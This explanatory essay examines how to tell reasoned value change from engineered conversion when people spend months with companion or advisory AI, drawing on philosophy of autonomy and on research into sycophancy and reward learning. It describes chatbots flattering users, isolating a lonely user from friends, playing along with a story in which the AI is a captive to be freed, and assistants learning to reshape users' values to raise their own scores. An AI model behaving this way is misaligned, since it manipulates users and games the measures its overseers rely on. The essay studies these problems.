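# Telling reasoned value change from engineered conversion in long relationships with AI

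## The question, and four cases to test answers on

Companion AI is software people use mainly for a relationship, and advisory AI is software they use mainly for guidance. One product may do both jobs, and some people talk with it every day for months. Some of these people's values change. A few will have reasoned their way to the new view, while for others the change looks more like something the conversations did to them. Philosophers, psychologists and courts have long tried to tell these apart when the influence came from a church, a spouse or a trusted adviser. The same problem now arises with chatbots, and it isn't rare. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) describes a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, of whom 68% had asked AI for advice and 33% had used it as a companion.

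Influence can't be wrong in itself, because everybody gets their values largely from other people, and a person whom nobody had influenced would hardly have values at all. Letting someone else lead isn't always a mistake either. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of lost autonomy in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude, and they took care not to count deference as harm. They point out that children defer to parents, and that adults sometimes choose relationships in which they hand over authority. The difference between good and bad cases must therefore lie in how the influence works, or in what it leaves the person able to do.

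Reasoned value change and engineered conversion are the two ends of a range. Reasoned value change comes from the person's own weighing of reasons and experience, and the person could have halted or redirected it. Engineered conversion is a broad change of outlook produced by a process that bypasses the person's judgment or closes off their alternatives. Despite the name, it can happen without anyone intending it. Many changes fit neither description, since people also drift into views out of habit or tiredness. Evaluators can't directly observe which process occurred in someone's mind, so they have to rely on markers, which are observable features of the process or its result that count as evidence one way or the other.

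### Beliefs, values and time

Value change means a lasting change in what a person cares about or judges right, as distinct from a change in a factual belief. Sharma and colleagues illustrate the difference with someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. A chatbot might lead them to think the land is degraded scrub when endangered species live there, a false belief that a survey of the site would correct. Or they might know about the species and still, under pressure they don't notice, come to think that economic need should override conservation. A survey can't settle whether that view is right, and the most anyone can ask is whether it is really theirs.

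In practice, beliefs and values are connected. What a person thinks about eating meat depends partly on what they believe about animal pain, so a false belief can also change a value. But the distinction determines what kind of check can work. Fact-checking will catch a chatbot that misleads people about the world, but not one that changes what they care about without saying anything false.

Time also matters, but most experiments on AI persuasion study a single exchange. One of these, *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), deals directly with moral judgment. In it, 53 young adults in Hong Kong rated the immorality of various acts, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly, on a nine-point scale. Each participant then discussed four scenarios with a chatbot secretly instructed to shift the rating, and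 four with a chatbot that avoided moral questions. The persuading chatbot argued for leniency if the first rating was above five and for strictness if it was below. Among the 47 people who returned about two weeks later, average ratings in the leniency condition fell from 7.48 before the chat to 6.98 just after it and 6.81 at the follow-up. Ratings of the control scenarios did not change significantly.

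One concern about the design is that the chatbot always pushed towards the middle of the scale, where extreme ratings tend to drift anyway when people rate twice, while the control scenarios had started near the middle. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled out this drift as the explanation. Even so, a half-point shift in how bad nepotism looks is much less than a changed outlook. The experiment does make it credible that one short conversation can move a moral judgment and that the change can last two weeks. Teng and colleagues acknowledge that it is unknown whether such shifts fade or build up over months of contact.

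In a long relationship with an AI, every message may pass an evaluator's check that it is true and offers a reason, yet the messages may still do harm together. For example, two hundred remarks about a tiresome friend are harmful even though a single one is harmless. Safety testing is poorly suited to detecting this kind of harm. Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2026), in *Technological folie à deux*, note that tests before release may rely on short simulated conversations, whereas some real ones run for days. Sharma and colleagues studied real conversations, but privacy rules limited them to one transcript at a time.

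### What a long AI relationship adds

These relationships are influential partly for the same reasons human ones are. A system with memory can bring up in June what its user confided in January, as an old friend could. But the system is also available at any hour, which no friend is, and a person who can always get an answer from one source has less reason to try another.

*Responsible Personalisation* (Andriella, Rezzani and colleagues, 2026), a paper about robots, distinguishes personalisation from customisation, in which the user picks the settings, and from adaptation, in which a machine responds to its surroundings without keeping any picture of the individual. The distinction also applies to chatbots. Unlike someone who chose a blunt tone, a user whose chatbot has gradually adjusted to their moods and sore points may not know this has happened, and so can't easily allow for it.

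Then there is training on user approval, which produces sycophancy: a model's tendency to agree with or flatter its user at the expense of accuracy. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out the mechanism. RLHF, short for reinforcement learning from human feedback, has two stages. In the first, people compare pairs of answers, and a separate reward model learns to give higher scores to the kind of answer they prefer. The usual assumption is that the chance of a rater preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between their scores:

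$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

In the second stage, developers train the chatbot to give answers that earn high scores, with a penalty for straying too far from the original model. In the idealised solution, each answer's new probability is its old probability times $e^{\beta r}$, rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. Here $r$ is the answer's score and $\beta$ is how strongly the training favours high-scoring answers.

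Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the original model agrees with a user's false belief 30% of the time. Raters prefer the agreeing answer to the correcting one in 73 of 100 comparisons, which corresponds to a score gap of one point. With $\beta = 1$, training multiplies the odds of agreement by about 2.7, so the model agrees 54% of the time. With $\beta = 2$, it agrees 76% of the time. A moderate preference among raters can therefore make agreement the model's usual response. But if the original model had agreed only 1% of the time, the same training at $\beta = 1$ would raise that to less than 3%.

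Shapira and colleagues prove the general version. Light training makes a model more sycophantic when answers that agree with the user get more reward on average than answers that correct the user, but it has little effect where the original model almost never agreed. Harder training is less predictable, because a few agreeing answers with very high rewards can increase sycophancy even when correcting answers get more reward on average. In their experiments, reward gaps between agreeing and correcting answers were common and shifted the model's behaviour in every set-up tried.

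Approval is only part of the explanation. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, measured 13 versions of small open models, from raw models that have only learned to predict text to released products. Every raw model already leaned towards an answer that someone in the prompt had endorsed, and leaned further for a professor than for an unreliable source. Dropping an answer because the user objected was largely absent from the raw models but present in every version with further training, including those that had learned from example answers but not yet from preferences. When the objection named an alternative, most of these later versions gave up firmly held answers about as often as shaky ones. These were multiple-choice questions with a right answer. Moral questions have no answer key, so the same behaviour would be harder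 to spot, and a user who wants to test an idea against the chatbot may only get their own view back.

A system that only agrees wouldn't argue a settled person out of their position, but it can turn a passing thought into a conviction by never challenging it. Users also seem to like conversations that may put their autonomy at risk. Sharma and colleagues found that the conversations they had flagged for moderate or severe risk of this kind got thumbs-up ratings above the baseline. They leave open whether this reflects a flaw in short-term ratings or a lasting human wish to defer. Either way, a company that trains on those ratings may be training towards the conversations that most need watching.

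Finally, the provider can alter the system. Human friends change too, but not overnight because of a company's decision. In April 2025 OpenAI rolled back an update to its GPT-4o model after the model had become so flattering that it was unreliable, according to *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026). The rollback was a correction, but the same power would let a provider make a companion clingier or shift an adviser's moral views for all its users at once, without telling them.

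### Four invented users

The four people below are invented. Each case isolates a difficulty, and any proposed standard should give sensible results for all of them.

Ana uses an advisory assistant, mostly for work. She starts an argument with it about eating meat, and they continue it over several months. When she asks for the case on the other side, the assistant gives it at full strength. She takes time away to think and returns with objections, some of which hold up. She eventually gives up meat. Her friends are mildly annoyed by the change, but they stay friends with her.

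Ben began using a companion app after a bad winter. It keeps telling him that nobody else understands him as it does, and when he mentions plans with friends, its replies sound hurt or doubtful. After eight months he has stopped seeing them. He now believes that human friendship is shallow and that loyalty belongs to whoever is always there. If he gave up the app, he would have nobody to talk to.

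Chloe uses a general-purpose chatbot. One evening she wonders aloud whether it minds being switched off. The chatbot plays along, she takes the question further, and its next answer goes further too. Within weeks they share a story in which the AI is a captive and she is called to free it. She has left her job to work on freeing it. Nobody at the company designed or wanted this, and much of the story came from Chloe.

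Dev consults an AI adviser on everything from his pension to his father's care. Its answers are courteous and, as far as anyone can tell, honest. He gradually adopts its entire moral outlook, including its views on questions he had never considered. He is happy with the result and says so. He has never tested any of these views against another person, a book or a different AI.

Ana's case is easy to classify as reasoned change, and any standard that classifies it as engineered conversion is wrong. Ben's should be almost as easy to classify as engineered. Chloe's is difficult for any standard that depends on finding someone to blame. Dev's is harder still, because nobody lied to him or cut him off from anyone, and he has no complaint.

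### What a usable standard needs

The candidate standards come from several fields and draw on self-determination, later approval or regret, the line between rational persuasion and manipulation, stage models of religious conversion, the disputed idea of brainwashing, and coercive control and undue influence. Most were designed for dealings between people. A standard needs three properties to be useful for evaluating AI.

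An answer must sort the cases without judging the content of the new values. If Ana had begun as a vegetarian and started eating meat after the same months of fair argument, the verdict should be the same. An evaluator who passes the original Ana but fails this one is only expressing a view about meat. This rule is hardest to follow with Chloe, because her mission sounds absurd. But people have reached odd convictions through honest thought, so the oddness alone doesn't show how she reached hers.

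The standard must also be observable. Sharma and colleagues define an inauthentic value judgment as one that is untrue to the person's own values. This definition is reasonable but very hard to apply, because a transcript seldom shows what those values are, so they mostly measured the potential for harm instead. Asking users only partly solves the problem. Rainie and Anderson (2026) found in *Human Purpose in Peril* that 22% of American users of language models said they had felt manipulated, but that figure leaves out anyone who was manipulated without feeling it. The participants in Hong Kong rated the chatbot that was trying to influence them as no more convincing and no less likable than the neutral one.

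It must also not condemn ordinary influence. That would be unfair to teachers, friends and good advisers, whose methods would be classed as abuse. Severe cases are also rare, so even a small error rate would produce mostly false alarms. Sharma and colleagues found severe risk to autonomy in fewer than one conversation in a thousand, which means at most 100 in 100,000. A test that caught all of those but wrongly flagged 1% of the other conversations would raise about 1,000 false alarms, at least ten for each real case. Most of the people it flagged would be in Ana's position or close to it.

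## When a change of values is a person's own

A standard that ignores the content of someone's new values has to look at how they came to hold them. The AI safety researcher Nora Ammann (2023) develops a version of this standard in *1. Premise one* and the posts that followed it. She calls changes of values legitimate or illegitimate, borrowing the terms from political philosophy, where a government that took power fairly can be legitimate even if it passes bad laws. She avoids asking whether the new values are good because a change of values also changes the standard by which the person would judge it. Ana used to think giving up meat was a pointless sacrifice and now thinks it is a duty, and neither view is a neutral basis for judging the change.

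Ammann's argument has three premises: human values can change, some changes are legitimate and others aren't, and AI systems can affect how values change. Its conclusion is that developers should avoid building AI that causes illegitimate changes or prevents legitimate ones.

### Whether values change at all

On her account, a new value may replace an old one, as when someone comes to think that animals matter morally and gives up meat. It may join existing ones, as when a person who values courage comes to value compassion too. Or the person may refine a value they already hold. Someone who took honesty to mean never stating a falsehood may come to think that misleading people with true statements is also dishonest.

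Ammann argues that a real change of values is one that could have gone another way. This is her reply to a sceptic who says these values were present all along. A child who hates violence may grow up to be a pacifist, or may decide that only a strong state can keep the peace, depending partly on what the child lives through. She adds that nobody is born with a complete picture of the world, so people meet things they have never considered and can't take a stand on them without acquiring a new value.

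One reader of Ammann's posts objected that a person's ultimate values are the ones they would never want to change, and that everything else is a means to them. Ammann discusses a similar objection, that a man who learns to love poetry may always have wanted pleasure and simply found a new source of it. She accepts that some values are harder to change than others, and disputes only that the deepest ones never change. The disagreement makes little difference to the four cases. Even if Ben has only ever wanted company and has merely changed his mind about where to find it, an evaluator still needs to know how he came to think his friends couldn't provide it.

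The first premise also has a good deal of evidence behind it. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews research from psychology and economics in which people's wants, goals, commitments and values shift over time, sometimes because of what they do. For example, people often like an option more after choosing it, mostly when their first preference was weak or uncertain. If moral views change the same way, Dev was easiest to influence on the questions he had never thought about.

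### Three people who came to love jazz

For the second premise, Ammann describes three people who come to value jazz. Daniel is so bored at a jazz concert that he falls asleep. But he suspects he is missing something, so he spends several weeks listening closely and going to more concerts. This is hard work at first, but eventually he loves the music. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses psychological techniques and drugs to make its members love it. Researchers dispute how well such techniques work, but the example only requires that they could work. Finley watches videos chosen by a recommender system. It shows many videos about the joys of jazz, and within weeks Finley is obsessed with the music.

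Daniel's change seems fine and Elsa's doesn't, though both now love jazz. Ammann explains the difference by how far each person determined the process and whether they could slow, stop or redirect it. Daniel acted on his own suspicion and could have quit at any point. Elsa may have gone to the first meeting freely, but the cult then exploited her psychology in ways that made it hard to turn back.

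Finley's case falls in between. Finley had no earlier sense that jazz might be worth the effort, the company designed its software mainly to make money, and such software can encourage compulsive viewing. But nobody coerced Finley, who could turn the app off. Ammann counts the change as partly legitimate and acknowledges that self-determination can't be the whole account.

The third premise, that AI can affect how values change, hardly needs defending after the Hong Kong experiment, but how it does so matters. *4. Risks from causing illegitimate value change (performative predictors)* describes an assistant whose measured performance depends on predicting what its user wants. The assistant could score better by learning the user's tastes or, without anyone intending it, by making them easier to predict, for instance by narrowing them until the user always wants a burger and fries.

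A reader who had worked on the problem replied that recommender systems don't necessarily make people predictable. Most pick whatever the user is most likely to click on next, and clickbait can get that click while making later behaviour harder to predict. The reader worried more about systems that developers train on results over many steps. Such a system can learn to change its user's values if doing so would raise its score. Even a well-meaning company could build one, because nobody knows how to write down which changes are acceptable. Ammann largely agreed. She added that whether an influence is a side effect depends on where one draws the boundary of the system, since a recommender that considers only the next click may be part of a company or a market that steers users over the long term.

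The same reader proposed judging an AI's influence by what the person would have valued without it. The burger-and-fries assistant would fail this test, but Ana's assistant could fail it too, because without those months of argument she would probably still eat meat and see nothing wrong with it. The reader conceded that the test may block beneficial changes and defended it as a limit on how bad the effects could get. It may work for that purpose, but it can't show whether a change is the person's own.

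### Choosing values one doesn't have yet

Daniel determined his own change, but he couldn't have chosen jazz for its beauty, because he couldn't hear the beauty yet. The philosopher L. A. Paul treats this as a general problem. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience*, she calls an experience transformative if it both teaches people something they could learn no other way and changes their core preferences. Her main example is becoming a parent.

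Such experiences cause trouble for the usual theory of rational choice, in which a person picks the act with the highest expected value:

$$EV(A) = \sum_i p_i \, u(o_i)$$

Here the $o_i$ are the possible outcomes of act $A$, $p_i$ is the probability of each, and $u(o_i)$ is how much the person values it. Someone who has never had the experience can't estimate $u$ reliably, and even if they could, $u$ will change. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that Ana at the start rates a life with meat at 7 and a life without it at 4, and that after the change she would rate them at 2 and 8. She should keep eating meat according to the first ratings and stop according to the second, and she can't work out which ratings to use by calculating more carefully.

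Philosophers have tried several ways round this. Elizabeth Harman argues that people can learn a lot beforehand, for example by looking after a much younger sibling. Richard Pettigrew would combine the preferences of a person's past, present and future selves, giving each a weight. Paul objects that this treats people's future selves like strangers whose interests they have to balance against their own. She suggests that people can instead choose an experience in order to discover who they will become. But Elsa would have discovered something new about herself in the cult too, and, as the philosopher Agnes Callard points out, Paul's suggestion gives people no way to prefer one discovery to another.

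Callard's own answer is aspiration, which she defines as "the rational process by which we work to care about" something new (quoted in Katsafanas, 2019, *Review of Agnes Callard, Aspiration*). An aspirant partly grasps some value, knows that this grasp is partial, and acts to improve it. Callard calls the reasons for doing so proleptic, meaning provisional reasons that the person will fully understand only later. For example, a beginner at wine tasting can't yet say what there is to notice in a good bottle, but can still reasonably pay attention and try again.

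Callard (2018), in *The Problem of Self-Creation*, then asks how such a change can be the person's own doing. She adapts a dilemma from the philosopher Galen Strawson. If the new value follows from values the person already has, they have only worked out what they were already committed to. If it has no rational connection with those values, its arrival isn't their doing. Callard answers that the standard comes from the person they are trying to become. Daniel judges his listening by how someone who loves jazz would listen, and he understands that person a little better each week.

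Callard accepts that parents, teachers and lovers can transform a person, but typically only if the person takes part. The person's share of the work shows in their struggle to stay interested and their repeated attempts to get it right. An evaluator can look for signs of this work in a transcript, such as Ana returning with objections. The lack of such signs is weaker evidence, because people also fall in love, or pick up a book in a waiting room, and come away with values they never worked towards. Signs of work aren't conclusive either, since a recruit can work very hard at becoming what a recruiter wants.

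The philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit gave more cautious advice, also described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. If people can't choose a transformation by calculation, they can at least choose reasonably by easing into it and putting off the point of no return, as a couple might by living together before marrying. This supports Ammann's second criterion, because a person who can't foresee what a change will be like has good reason to keep a way back. The drawback of gradual change is that no single step may look momentous. Love can grow this way from coffee to dinner to decades together, and so can a long relationship with an AI, in which the user could stop at any step but never sees a reason to.

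### Values with an acceptable history

In *Liberalism and Individual Positive Freedom*, John Christman (1991) describes a woman whose culture taught her from childhood that wives should be humble and subservient, however unhappy it makes them. She now lives in a society with plenty of opportunities for women. Her husband abuses her but tells her she can leave whenever she wants, and she wants to stay. She would be free if freedom meant only the absence of obstacles, but Christman thinks she isn't, because the way she acquired her values never let her consider them in the light of reasonable alternatives.

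His test is therefore about a desire's history. A desire is a person's own if it meets four conditions:

1. The person was in a position to reflect on how the desire developed.
2. They didn't resist that development when they attended to it, or wouldn't have resisted if they had attended to it.
3. Their lack of resistance didn't come from anything that inhibits self-reflection, unless they had autonomously chosen to expose themselves to it, free of such influences.
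4. The judgments involved, and the desires that result, are minimally rational.

The fourth condition rules out glaring inconsistency and little else. Christman doesn't require true beliefs or good values, because he wants to stop a government from overriding people's wishes in the name of their own freedom. The second condition concerns only the process, so a person may dislike the idea of falling in love with a particular colleague and still have no complaint about how it happened.

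In *Autonomy, Self-Knowledge, and Liberal Legitimacy*, Christman later changed the test to whether a person who knew how they came by a value would feel deeply alienated from it, wanting to reject it and feeling it as an outside constraint. Suppose a woman learns that she is devoted to a revolution only because somebody once kidnapped and tortured her, a memory she had suppressed. If she would then disown the cause, her devotion isn't autonomous. Someone who thinks their parents were too strict but still accepts how they turned out can pass the test. The person's reflection must also be free of distortion, for example from drugs, intimidation or schooling that left little room for questions. Saying one is glad about a change isn't enough, because one may not know how it came about.

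Christman differs from Ammann on the ability to turn back. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, his 2009 book *The Politics of Persons* denies that autonomous people must be able to revise their commitments, because some commitments define a person too completely. A parent who couldn't stop loving their child is an example. The two views are compatible if people need to be able to turn back only while the change is under way.

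The reviewer for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews thinks the test is too weak because the reflection it requires may be hypothetical. Someone who has never asked what a good life is could pass, provided they wouldn't object if they did ask. That describes Dev quite well. The reviewer wants at least some actual reflection, and an evaluator would too, since it leaves evidence that hypothetical reflection doesn't. But a test can require too much reflection. Christman imagines a woman who announces at breakfast that she has been reconsidering the value of her relationship. Her partner will be shaken even if she has decided to stay.

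### Upbringing, new friends and medication

Any account of legitimate value change should apply to ordinary life, and childhood is the hardest test. A small child can't stop or redirect their upbringing, so Ammann's second criterion, applied strictly, would make every childhood illegitimate. She says she has yet to test her account on parenting and education. Christman admits that his conditions assume adults whose childhoods were not manipulative, an assumption he calls highly artificial. He proposes that adults assess child-rearing by looking back and asking whether they would object to the practices that formed them, and whether those practices left them able to think about the question. This suggests a better version of the criterion for children, under which parents needn't let a four-year-old veto lessons about sharing but should raise someone who can eventually question what they taught.

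Joining a new social circle is a milder case. One of Ammann's readers remarked that people often put on a group's values like a mask, then find it easier to adopt them sincerely because others notice a half-hearted performance. The reader saw nothing wrong with this, and it would be odd to call someone a victim because they took up hiking and green politics after making friends with hikers. They may have done little reasoning and no aspiring. Yet most people who learned that they had picked up an opinion from their friends would probably keep it, which is enough for Christman to count it as their own. Conformity alone is therefore not a sign of engineered conversion. More telling signs are how much the person would lose by leaving the group and whether they still know anybody outside it.

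Medication raises a different problem, because a drug can change someone's values without any reasoning on their part. The same reader considered a rule against anything that physically rearranges the brain. The rule correctly excludes changes caused by an iron rod through the skull or by heroin, but it also excludes those caused by antidepressants. The patient's consent may not be enough to make a change their own, since they might consent to a drug that nearly always helps or does nothing, and be the rare person in whom it causes schizophrenia. Christman's third condition resolves most of this difficulty. It allows people to expose themselves to something that clouds reflection if they chose it with a clear head, and a patient who chose relief from depression did not choose schizophrenia. The condition is less helpful when the illness itself clouds the patient's judgment, since some patients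 can assess the treatment properly only once it has begun to work.

The reader's last example is harder for everyone. A gentle person is offered a million dollars to take a pill that makes them one per cent more like a mass murderer, and each pill makes the next easier to accept. The person consents to each pill, knows what it does and could stop at any time, but still becomes someone their earlier self would have dreaded. This is a serious objection to Ammann's second criterion, because a process can leave people fully able to stop while gradually weakening their wish to stop.

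Another reader asked whether a legitimate change needs an exit at all. If stopping halfway across a hanging bridge is dangerous, it makes sense to commit to the crossing. An irreversible change might likewise be acceptable if the person endorsed it now and a wiser future version of them would endorse it too. Ammann saw the attraction of this but doubted that there is a single wiser version of anyone, or that others could find out what it would accept. She admitted that her criterion would forbid pressing a button that made everyone in the world peaceful, unless people could back out. She would accept that rather than risk what might happen without the criterion. Her caution seems right for AI products, because users may not know they are making a commitment the way someone crossing a bridge does. Ben installed an app for company and had no idea he was committing himself to anything.

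### The ability to redirect as a marker

The ability to change course is one of the more useful markers because part of it is visible in behaviour. The best evidence for it is that the person has used it, as Ana did by asking for the other side and taking time away. Failed attempts, such as Ben's plans with friends, are evidence against it. Dev has never tried to change course, so his transcripts don't show what would happen if he did. An evaluator could find out by running test conversations in which a simulated user announces a break, disagrees, or returns to an earlier opinion.

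Evaluators would need to distinguish argument from obstruction. A good adviser may push back hard when a client wants to drop a sound plan, but the client remains free to drop it. A sycophantic chatbot creates the opposite error. It often gives way as soon as the user objects, as Yao and colleagues found, so it takes no effort to redirect and would pass the test. It would still be a poor companion for someone going wrong, because people change course when they realize they are off it.

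### The harm in avoiding all influence

Ammann's second risk is the harm a developer could do by building an AI that never affects anyone's values, perhaps because influence is so hard to judge. A society that systematically kept people from pursuits like Daniel's would deny them a freedom, even if it left their existing values untouched. She also extends an argument of John Stuart Mill's. People have often been wrong about what is good, so they need room to change their minds.

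She explains how an AI could take up that room through value collapse, an idea from the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen. Values direct attention, so when people turn a value into an explicit measure, they attend to what the measure captures and stop noticing the rest. Students who care about their grade average may lose sight of curiosity or wisdom, which grades capture badly, and then have no way to notice the loss. Ammann doesn't want to abolish explicit measures, which are useful for comparing and combining information, but she worries about powerful systems that pursue them everywhere. She imagines George, who asks an AI assistant which hobby to take up. If it selects only for the values he already has, he may never come across the hobby that would have surprised him.

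An assistant that leaves its user's values alone isn't neutral, because it can keep the person as they were when it first modelled them. If an assistant refused to discuss the ethics of meat and kept suggesting steak recipes because Ana had liked them last year, it would hinder a change she could have reasoned her way to. Evaluators can do similar damage by intervening too early. The philosopher Farbod Akhlaghi argues for a duty not to interfere when people autonomously choose a transformative experience to find out who they will become.

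### Verdicts on Ana and Chloe

Ana's change is her own on all of these accounts. She started the argument, controlled its pace, and did the kind of work that Callard describes. None of the criteria depends on what she concluded about meat, so the Ana who moved from vegetarianism to eating meat also passes. The verdict on the first Ana could change if the developer had secretly trained the assistant to promote vegetarianism, because she might resent the process once she learned of it. The transcript could sound fair and still not reveal the training. Applying Christman's test to an AI therefore requires information from the provider as well as from the user.

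Chloe's case is mixed. She raised the subject, led much of the conversation and could have ended it, so by Ammann's criteria her case is close to Finley's. She also worked at her mission as hard as any aspirant. But an aspirant is trying to get something right, and the chatbot gave her nothing to check the story against because it played along with each new turn.

Christman's test gives the clearest result. Suppose Chloe understood that the chatbot had been following her lead, and that a different question that first evening might have produced a different story. If she would then disown the mission, it was never fully hers, even though nobody set out to convert her. The conviction that shutting down an AI wrongs it would be her own if she still held it after time away from the chatbot, even if her friends found it strange. She seems more likely to disown the mission, because her confidence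 rests on answers that she mistook for independent testimony. But she would have to think this through outside the story, and an evaluator with only her transcripts can't tell whether she still can.

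## Whether later approval or regret settles the matter

An evaluator who can't tell from the transcripts how someone's values changed could wait and ask the person. Under this test, a change was legitimate if the person later endorses it, and regret counts against it. The test is appealing because it lets the person whose values changed decide, it applies whatever the new values are, and a company could run it as a survey. People already reason this way about a strict piano teacher they resented at ten and are grateful to at thirty.

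The approval test is simpler than Christman's because it relies on whether people say they approve of the change. They don't have to know how it came about or reflect on it without distortion.

### Frankfurt's account of endorsement

Harry Frankfurt's *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971) provides the best-known philosophical support for the test. It distinguishes first-order desires, such as wanting a drug, from second-order desires, or desires about one's own desires. Two addicts may crave the same drug equally, but the unwilling addict wants not to act on the craving and experiences it as a force other than his own, while the willing addict is content to act on it. For Frankfurt, a person exercises free will by ensuring that the desire that moves them to act is the one they want to be moved by.

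A second-order desire is still a desire, though, so we can ask whether the person endorses it too, and so on without end. Frankfurt later appealed instead to a separate attitude he called satisfaction, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Personal Autonomy*. Roughly, a satisfied person doesn't want to change how their desires are arranged.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002), accounts of this kind imply that an addict governs herself as long as she has no objection to her addiction, regardless of where her attitudes came from or whether they are well informed. Frankfurt was writing about action rather than changes of values, but his account provides the rationale for the approval test. On that account, if Ben now stands wholeheartedly behind his new values, he governs himself when he acts on them, however he came by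 them.

### Mele's counterexample

The philosopher Alfred Mele devised a case in which approval is no evidence that a change of values was reasoned. Ann is a philosopher who works twelve hours a day and loves it. Her colleague Beth is just as talented but decided long ago, after careful thought, that other things matter more. Their dean wants Beth to publish more, so he hires brainwashers, who secretly give her Ann's values overnight. Beth wakes up eager to work. She approves of her new priorities when she examines them, because the brainwashers also replaced the standards she judges them by.

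Frankfurt's account does not distinguish Ann from Beth. Yet 1000-Word Philosophy's *Manipulation and Moral Responsibility* (2019) notes that the treatment appears to undermine Beth's autonomy, and many philosophers conclude from such cases that responsibility depends partly on a person's history. Mele later drew a starker contrast between two killers. Chuck hardened himself against other people's suffering over many years, while Sally was gentle until brainwashers gave her values like his. Many people would hold Chuck responsible for his killing but not Sally for hers, although the two had similar values when they acted.

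A defender of Frankfurt can reply that Ann didn't choose her starting values either. Another of Mele's cases supports this reply: a goddess creates a man so that he will bring about a particular event thirty years later. If her planning takes away his freedom, it is hard to explain why ordinary genes and upbringing don't. Sripada's *What Makes a Manipulated Agent Unfree?* describes two rival explanations of why manipulated people seem unfree. Incompatibilists, who think nobody is free if outside causes determine everything they do, point to the person's lack of ultimate control. Many compatibilists, who think freedom can coexist with such causes, point instead to the damage manipulation does to the person's psychological capacities. Only the second explanation helps an evaluator, because Ana and Ben lack ultimate control equally.

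When one process produces both a person's values and their approval, as in Beth's case, the approval is no evidence about the process. No chatbot can do to a user what the brainwashers did to Beth, but slower influence can also produce both. Ben now believes that loyalty belongs to whoever is always there, so he approves of the companion that taught him this. But real changes are seldom as complete as Beth's. Ben may still remember what he liked about his friends, and he may hold older values that give him grounds to object. Approval is better evidence when more of the earlier person survives the change.

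### Whose evaluation an AI should serve

Developers can build the approval test into an AI's training without meaning to. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) analyse the consequences. The usual mathematical model of an AI assistant represents what a person wants with one fixed reward function, a rule that scores everything that happens. Carroll and colleagues instead give the person a cognitive state, written $\theta$, which covers preferences, beliefs and emotions, and which the AI's actions can change. Each state has its own reward function, so the same event can score well or badly depending on which state's reward function is used.

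Their example is Alice, who has health problems and asks her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. The assistant's developers trained it to maximise her future satisfaction, and it learned that soothing her worries about her health works better than nagging her. It eventually helps her eat badly, and she is truly satisfied, though the earlier Alice would have been horrified.

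Let $R_\theta(t)$ be the score that the person in state $\theta$ gives to what happens at step $t$. Over $H$ steps, a developer could add up the scores in at least three ways:

$$U_{\text{initial}} = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta_0}(t) \qquad U_{\text{real-time}} = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta_t}(t) \qquad U_{\text{final}} = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta_H}(t)$$

The first uses the person's original values throughout. The second uses the values they hold at each moment, and the third uses the values they end up with, which amounts to the approval test. Invented ratings for Ben illustrate how much the result depends on which values are used.

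| | Life with friends | Life with the companion | Effect of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben's ratings before | 8 | 3 | −5 |
| Ben's ratings after | 2 | 9 | +7 |

By Ben's old values, the change makes his life five points worse, so a system that maximises the initial score would leave his friendships alone. If developers instead ask him afterwards how much better his life has become, he reports a gain of seven points, and a system they train on such reports learns to cause the change. A system that maximises the final score in the formula would also cause the change, but by a margin of only one point, because Ben would rate his life 9 if he changed and 8 if he didn't.

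Whether changing Ben gets a higher real-time score than leaving him alone depends on how many months are counted. Suppose Ben spends the first month with the companion while still holding his old values, and holds the new ones from then on. Over $N$ months, changing him scores $3 + 9(N-1)$ points and leaving him alone scores $8N$. The totals are equal at six months, and changing him scores higher from the seventh. Training a system on results over a few weeks would therefore not reward it for changing him, but training it on results over a year would. The comparison assumes that a 9 from the new Ben means the same as a 9 from the old one, which nobody can check.

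Carroll and colleagues conclude that scoring an AI by people's final values gives it "carte blanche" to influence them, because the objections of their earlier selves don't count. They compare this with the standard training of chatbots on human feedback, in which raters judge answers after reading them. A model trained this way can do well by flattering the rater, sounding authoritative or hiding information.

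Relying on the original values also has problems. Carroll and colleagues imagine Bob, who is a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his preferences. If he later happens to become more reasonable, a system that still serves the original Bob will try to convert him back. They also adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet even if it makes him unhappy. An assistant that serves this ambition would encourage him to take up a life he then hates and keep him there.

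They compare eight such objectives and find that each either encourages unwanted influence or is too cautious to be very useful. The most cautious one lets an AI act only if every version of the person it could bring about would prefer the result to having no AI. This protects Ben, because his earlier self would lose by the change. But it would also stop Ana's assistant from persuading her to give up meat, because her earlier self rated life without meat lower. Under this objective, the AI could do nothing in many settings.

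The formulas can't distinguish Ana's case from Ben's because they contain only ratings, not how the change happened. Carroll and colleagues similarly point out that the same numbers can describe an objectionable influence or a welcome one, depending on the story told about them. They suggest including people's preferences about how their values change as well as about the values they end up with. Ana could then say that she is willing to lose an argument but not to be worn down. The evaluation would then take account of the process of change, which is where Ammann located legitimacy.

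### A search through 1.5 million conversations

Sharma and colleagues looked for regret, among other signs, in Claude conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025. They distinguished the potential for distortion from distortion that had already happened. A conversation had that potential if Claude could leave someone with false beliefs, or if the person was handing over moral judgments or personal decisions to it. They also rated four conditions that might make harm more likely: treating Claude as an authority, attachment to it, dependence on it, and vulnerability.

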